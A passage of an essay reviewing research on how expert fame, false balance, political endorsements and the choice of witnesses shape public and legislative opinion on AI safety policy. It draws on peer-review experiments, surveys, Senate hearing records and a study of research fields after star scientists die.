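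Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review and considers it well established that authors' identities affect reviewers. The effect varies a lot in size and direction. When the American Economic Review hid the names on about half of roughly 1,500 submissions, 10.6 percent of those papers were successful, compared with 14.1 percent of the rest. But authors from the top five departments did about equally well either way. At the British Medical Journal, reviewers who couldn't see the names were less likely to recommend rejection. A well-known professor probably gets a much smaller advantage than Smith did, and sometimes none.

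Another experiment in Boudreau's review is relevant to experts who own AI companies or run safety organisations. Leslie John and colleagues told some reviewers about authors' financial conflicts of interest. The reviewers said such conflicts were important and that they could correct for them, but disclosure didn't change their ratings. Perhaps they were already judging the papers on their merits. Still, the result gives little reason to think disclosure alone will make a legislator discount advice from an expert with a conflict of interest.

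### One expert on each side

Journalists often quote one expert for a claim and one against it. Critics call this false balance when nearly all experts agree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers can correct for it when they are shown how many experts hold each view.

Koehler used four statements that a panel of leading American economists had already voted on. About 400 people each read one statement and saw how the panel had voted. Some also read a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

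| Statement | Economists who agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

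The comments made readers see less agreement on the first two statements and had little effect on the others. Readers also became less willing to say that economists agreed enough about carbon taxes or taxi fares to guide government policy. The effects were modest. The comments accounted for about 3 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in perceived agreement and 2 percent in answers to the policy question. But these readers could see that 93 percent of the panel agreed, information that newspaper readers usually don't have.

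The order of the comments also affected answers to the policy question. Readers' answers averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the critic's did.

Koehler also ran three similar experiments with film reviews. Quoting the most positive and most negative review of each film made people less able to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each quotation and so couldn't skip it. A televised debate also makes disagreement hard to ignore, so it might mislead viewers more than two quotations in an article would.

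Stating the consensus clearly can help. In experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp, described by Northwestern University (2022), emphasising the broader agreement among experts reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. This is consistent with Koehler, because a remedy can reduce the distortion without removing it.

An interview that sets Hinton against LeCun on extinction is less misleading than a similar one about climate change, because AI researchers are divided about extinction. False balance is a bigger danger for claims that most researchers accept, such as the one in Field's survey that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A story that quoted one supporter and one critic of that claim could make opinion look evenly split.

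Correcting the impression might not change many minds about policy, though. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans how economists were divided on five policy issues. The Americans' opinions changed only by small to moderate amounts, and the public had only modest trust in economists.

### What scientists lose by taking sides

In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design.

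Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). Zhang then offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. The share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article fell from 37 to 23 percent. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and the endorsement had no clear effect on what either group thought of the candidates.

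John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University had found much less harm in 2014. As a co-author explained in The Conversation, they invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson and showed Americans his biography and one of six Facebook posts. The posts ranged from reporting a recent finding to recommending a specific policy. According to PsyPost (2017), five of the six did not harm the credibility of Wilson or other climate scientists. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants.

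The two studies may differ because voters punish scientists for backing a candidate but tolerate them backing a policy. But the studies also differ in their power to detect harm. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives Kotcher's sample as 1,235, or about 206 people per post if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects a drop of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters made up about 40 percent of the people analysed. The average drop in trust that *Nature* was well informed, across both groups of voters, was therefore 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.11, or about 0.27. Kotcher's study could easily have missed a loss of that size, especially if it was concentrated in one party.

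A scientist's support for an AI safety bill is closer to Wilson's posts than to *Nature*'s endorsement, as long as both parties have members on each side of the bill. The risk would grow if one party adopted the bill as its own. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed Kotcher's findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

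Opponents can also try to make a source look partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. Doubts about a source's expertise may matter less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which policy messages were about as persuasive when attributed to an AI as when attributed to a human policy expert.

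Both experiments used AI-written text, so they are only suggestive about human experts. If the pattern holds for people, LeCun's accusation that many AI safety advocates have an agenda could damage them more than his calling Amodei deluded.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics have long argued that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five headlines about either catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

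The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group, including the control group, thought these present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and asked each participant about every harm on the list instead of one from each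 category.

The results are good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public indifferent to present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about how a legislature divides its limited time. For a closer test, researchers could give people a fixed budget to divide between present harms and extinction risks, then measure whether extinction headlines changed the split.

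### Endorsements of AI rules

The most relevant experiment would show people the same AI safety proposal and vary only who supported it: a scientist, a lab executive, a party leader or nobody. Such experiments are very hard to find, even among the many studies of AI and public opinion from 2025 and 2026, in which researchers have mostly varied other things.

- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the features of possible AI rules in seven countries. Its survey also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while their political ideology made no clear difference.
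- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effects on the environment. The good news lowered support for regulation.
- *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered for June 2026, was designed to measure support for AI regulation after participants watched different videos and read different economic information.

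Brodeur and colleagues found that a short message can change opinions about AI rules, but their result doesn't show whether a famous messenger would change them more.

Experiments on other policies suggest that party leaders would have some influence. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a trade agreement and varied which party supported it. People liked it significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, a correction reduced people's fears about vaccines only when it came from a leader of their own party.

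These results may not apply to AI yet, because voters have no strong party line to follow. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey of 1,330 adults in which two in three said the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) were puzzled by this lack of conflict and studied it with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

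A clear signal from a party leader could change this quickly, and would probably matter more than another scientist's signature. This is a guess based on experiments about trade and vaccines, which had been politically contested long before the experiments, so people already knew which side they were meant to be on.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that the share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, with the larger increase among Republicans. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared around that time, so a before-and-after survey can't show which of them, if any, caused the increase.

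### Would legislators and executives react the same way?

An author's name swayed Huber's reviewers even though they were specialists who had the whole manuscript. Status may have a larger effect on legislators, because a legislator who can't check a claim about AI has more reason to rely on the person making it. Lab executives have staff who can check technical claims, so a famous outsider may influence them less.

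Other differences suggest that famous names would sway a governor less than they swayed participants in the experiments. Reviewers saw one name, while Newsom heard from Hinton and Bengio on one side and from Li and Ng on the other. Their influence might largely cancel out, though none of these experiments tested that. A governor also has to consider donors, voters and the cost of the measure. He has months to reconsider a first impression, whereas most of the survey experiments measured opinions within minutes.

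A legislature that decides as a group may still favor famous people if its members share that bias. Boudreau describes an Australian study in which two separate panels judged the same 60 funding applications and agreed on 83 percent of them, which suggests that panels are more consistent than individual reviewers. But both panels could see the applicants' names, so they could have shared the same bias.

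Voting can make a shared bias worse. In Huber's experiment, 77 percent of reviewers would have let the paper through under Smith's name, compared with 35 percent under Inoua's. If three such reviewers voted independently and the majority decided, the paper's chance of getting through would be 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that one reviewer says yes. That works out to 87 percent under Smith's name and 28 percent under Inoua's, so the gap grows from about 43 percentage points to 59. A committee helps most when its members make different mistakes, or when some of them have read the bill closely enough to argue with the others.

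Legislators are hard to test directly because there are so few of them and they rarely answer surveys. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states about AI policy, a respectable number for this kind of research. If an experimenter told only half of a group that size about a laureate's endorsement, the endorsement would have to change support by more than 20 percentage points to be detected reliably. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent would take nearly 1,500 people in each half.

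Legislative offices would be easier to reach than legislators. Researchers could send them briefings on the same real bill, vary which supporter the first paragraph names, and count how many offices ask for a meeting. This would show whether a famous supporter makes offices more willing to discuss a proposal, though the vote would still come months later and depend on many other things.

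## Studies of who is quoted, cited and consulted

Legislators are hard to recruit for experiments, but their witness lists and the newspapers they read are public. Researchers have used these sources to find out whose views on AI are heard.

### Famous people from other fields

In the mid-2010s, Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Elon Musk, who made his name with cars and rockets, were among the best-known people warning that AI might end humanity. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed such statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their impact on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", meaning people whose undoubted expertise in one field gets them listened to in another.

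A newspaper reports Hawking's opinion because readers know his name, and an official writing about AI cites the newspaper. The next journalist can then say, without being dishonest, that governments take Hawking's warning seriously. But a reference to Hawking in a government report only proves that officials knew of the warning. They may have added a famous name to a conclusion they had already reached.

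Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended bringing them into policymaking. But a journalist who wanted a worried computer scientist could have found one. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website in May 2015, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Krakovna pointed readers to a list of respected AI researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a coming leap in AI. The list isn't evidence of how common such views were, because its compiler had looked specifically for people who held them.

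Geoffrey Hinton later filled that gap. In a talk titled *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos notes that researchers on neural networks, Hinton's field, used to avoid the term "AI" because they feared raising unrealistic expectations. Hinton's return to the term helped make neural networks and AI nearly synonymous. Nobody can dismiss him as an outsider to the technology, but he still has to go beyond his expertise to predict how governments and armies would respond to it.

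Newspapers don't always favour computer scientists, even those willing to write. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorts 74 articles from the Swedish press by their authors' occupations. Academics wrote 31 of them, and computer science was the most common discipline, but none of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. The articles on that subject came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers. A single author wrote all four of the articles by mathematicians, so one persistent person can affect the results in a sample this small.

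Extinction also makes up a small share of news coverage of AI risks, despite the fame of the people who discuss it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares this coverage in six regions, and existential threats account for at most 9 percent of it in any region.

### How the AI safety community produces experts

People who worry about catastrophic risk no longer depend on Hawking's kind of fame, because they have built institutions of their own. Ahmed and colleagues describe these in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, then examine four ways in which the resulting community spreads its ideas:

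- career advice and web forums
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions.

A student can discover AI safety on a forum, get advice on a career in it, win an essay prize and publish a paper, mostly among people who already share the concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the community avoided some of academia's problems by working outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

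Funding networks overlap too. Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI risk and helped find the participants who were worried about that risk. When people share funders and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no such ties.

Members of the community like to put numbers on their beliefs, and their habit of estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)", has reached the US Senate. According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023 by asking all 17 guests for their p(doom). Some guests found it surreal to hear the question in the Senate. Stuart Russell objected that people would decide the outcome, so it shouldn't be predicted like the weather.

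Ahmed and colleagues chose to study this community in depth and did not cover parallel ones. Their account therefore shows how its ideas spread, but not whether the community is more closed than, for example, the academics who study algorithmic bias.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

The quarrel between the Future of Life Institute and Timnit Gebru's group over the pause letter may have been limited to a few prominent people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for the same split between safety and ethics among ordinary researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. About 45 percent used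 only safety terms, 46 percent used only ethics terms, and the rest used both.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1 percent of links joined two people in the same field. Their other figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, only about 51 of the 100 links would have been within a field, so the sizes of the two groups don't explain the separation.

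The split between safety and ethics is less complete than it sounds, because just over half of the authors in this network used both safety and ethics terms in their work. The published percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side.

They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. This is weak evidence, because the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. It mostly reflects that some authors have far more collaborators than others. There is better evidence of separation in how few pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other within five steps: 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent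 under shuffled labels.

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not who reads whom. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations because a citation is an ambiguous signal. For example, the pause letter's organisers cited Gebru's paper, so a citation count would have recorded a friendly link between two groups that were about to fall out.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics in politics. At the conferences, ethics kept a share of roughly 5 to 7 percent throughout, so their figures don't show safety driving it out there.

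The biggest change came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580. This was just after the pause letter and the extinction statement, but also just after the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers much more capable models to study.

Silva and Oduro also found that 78 percent of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 percent of safety papers. Some of this gap arises because they defined ethics research as research on such harms. More surprisingly, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming or the control of uncooperative models. The dangers that famous scientists describe to newspapers are nearly absent from these conferences, though the count leaves out company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on these dangers appears.

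### Who gets invited

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which the witness list doesn't quite support. Leach labels eight of the 21 witnesses, or 38 percent, as industry alone. The share rises to 62 percent if it includes another five who had a partial or former industry role, but two of those are Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Margaret Mitchell, one of the industry's best-known critics.

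Senators heard three or four witnesses at each of these hearings, few enough that one point of view could easily be left out. By comparison, congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 averaged about ten witnesses, according to a record Ban, Park and You compiled of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses.

The first of Schumer's nine closed forums in 2023 drew 22 participants, including the heads of the largest technology companies, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to letting companies lobby Congress with nobody there to push back.

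International bodies can draw on a different mix of sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain, lists the organisations that reviewed it.

| Occasion | Participants | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Six Senate hearings, 2023–24 | 21 witnesses | 8 from industry alone, 5 with a partial or former industry role |
| First seven Senate forums, 2023 | 127 guests | 13 from labour unions |
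| Forum on doomsday scenarios | 17 guests | At least 6 who worked for or invested in technology companies |
| Forum on national security | 21 guests | 2 from civil society groups, 1 from a union |
| Review of the international report | 48 organisations | 30 listed as civil society, 18 as industry |

The last row looks the most balanced, but its labels are applied loosely. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The report is also not binding, so companies have less reason to fight over who reviews it.

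More recent hearings suggest that a witness doesn't need to be famous if the inviting party knows what they will say. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists three witnesses for a hearing that September: the president of a trade association, a think-tank economist, and a Brookings Institution scholar marked "Minority Witness". The following week, a House Judiciary subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI rules. All three of the Republicans' witnesses argued that it should, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

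Sam Altman is one of the few people who are invited to testify whatever position they take. In 2023 he asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Two years later, he suggested at a Senate hearing that the industry could work out the right standards for itself, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

Witness lists also miss most of the contact between companies and Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used five years of disclosure records to count lobbyists who reported working on AI. Such lobbyists made up one in four federal lobbyists by early 2026, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Public Citizen campaigns for stricter rules, and a count of lobbyists doesn't show how much time each one spent on AI. Even so, a company with year-round lobbyists has many more chances to make its case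 than a professor who testifies once.

### Influence or selection?

None of these counts shows that the people consulted changed anything. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the pause letter, testified at the second of the six Senate hearings. There, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

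Leach argues that industry witnesses were more successful, because senators adopted their way of talking about AI. The order of events supports some of the examples. At the first hearing, Altman said that future systems might help to cure cancer but that current ones couldn't. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. Leach also quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony.

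Invitations also lead to more invitations. Suppose two equally knowledgeable experts have each appeared in the news once, and journalists choose between them in proportion to their past appearances. Whoever gets the next quotation then has a two-in-three chance of getting the one after that. In the long run, every split between the two is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one of them ends up with more than three-quarters of the quotations. In that case, a later count would make one look like a leading authority and the other like a minor figure, even though they are equally knowledgeable.

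A public dispute can start this process. Few people outside her field knew Helen Toner, a policy researcher, until she helped dismiss Altman in November 2023. The following year she testified at the Senate hearing "Insiders' Perspectives". The dispute probably got her the invitation, though a committee might have called someone with her expertise anyway.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

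To separate influence from selection, researchers need cases in which a prominent person leaves a field for reasons unrelated to the state of that field. An early death usually qualifies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research areas after eminent life scientists died prematurely. An earlier version of the paper covered 452 scientists.

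They compared each dead scientist's research area with areas led by similar scientists who were still alive, because research output tends to grow anyway. If outsiders' papers rose from 100 to 150 a year in the areas with living leaders and from 100 to 163 in the others, the deaths would account for the extra 13 papers, an increase of about 8.7 percent over 150.

The real result was similar to the invented example. The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell sharply, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent on average, according to the earlier version by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of these outsiders were new to the area. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive.

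The star didn't have to block newcomers personally. They may have expected hostile reviewers, or thought that the most interesting questions already belonged to someone. After the star's death, they still avoided some areas and entered mainly where they could expect less hostility to ideas from outside the field.

If AI safety worked the same way, a few famous scientists could be keeping other proposals out of the discussion without meaning to. But an 8.6 percent rise in papers is a modest effect, and it was measured in narrow research areas where colleagues control publication and grants. Hinton and LeCun don't control what a governor reads, and an AI safety proposal needs support from officials and companies as well as researchers.

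Departures also work differently in AI, because someone who leaves a company can still speak publicly, unlike a scientist who has died. Hinton drew far more attention to AI's dangers after leaving Google than while working there, and Jacob Coxon was hardly known to the public until he resigned from Anthropic.
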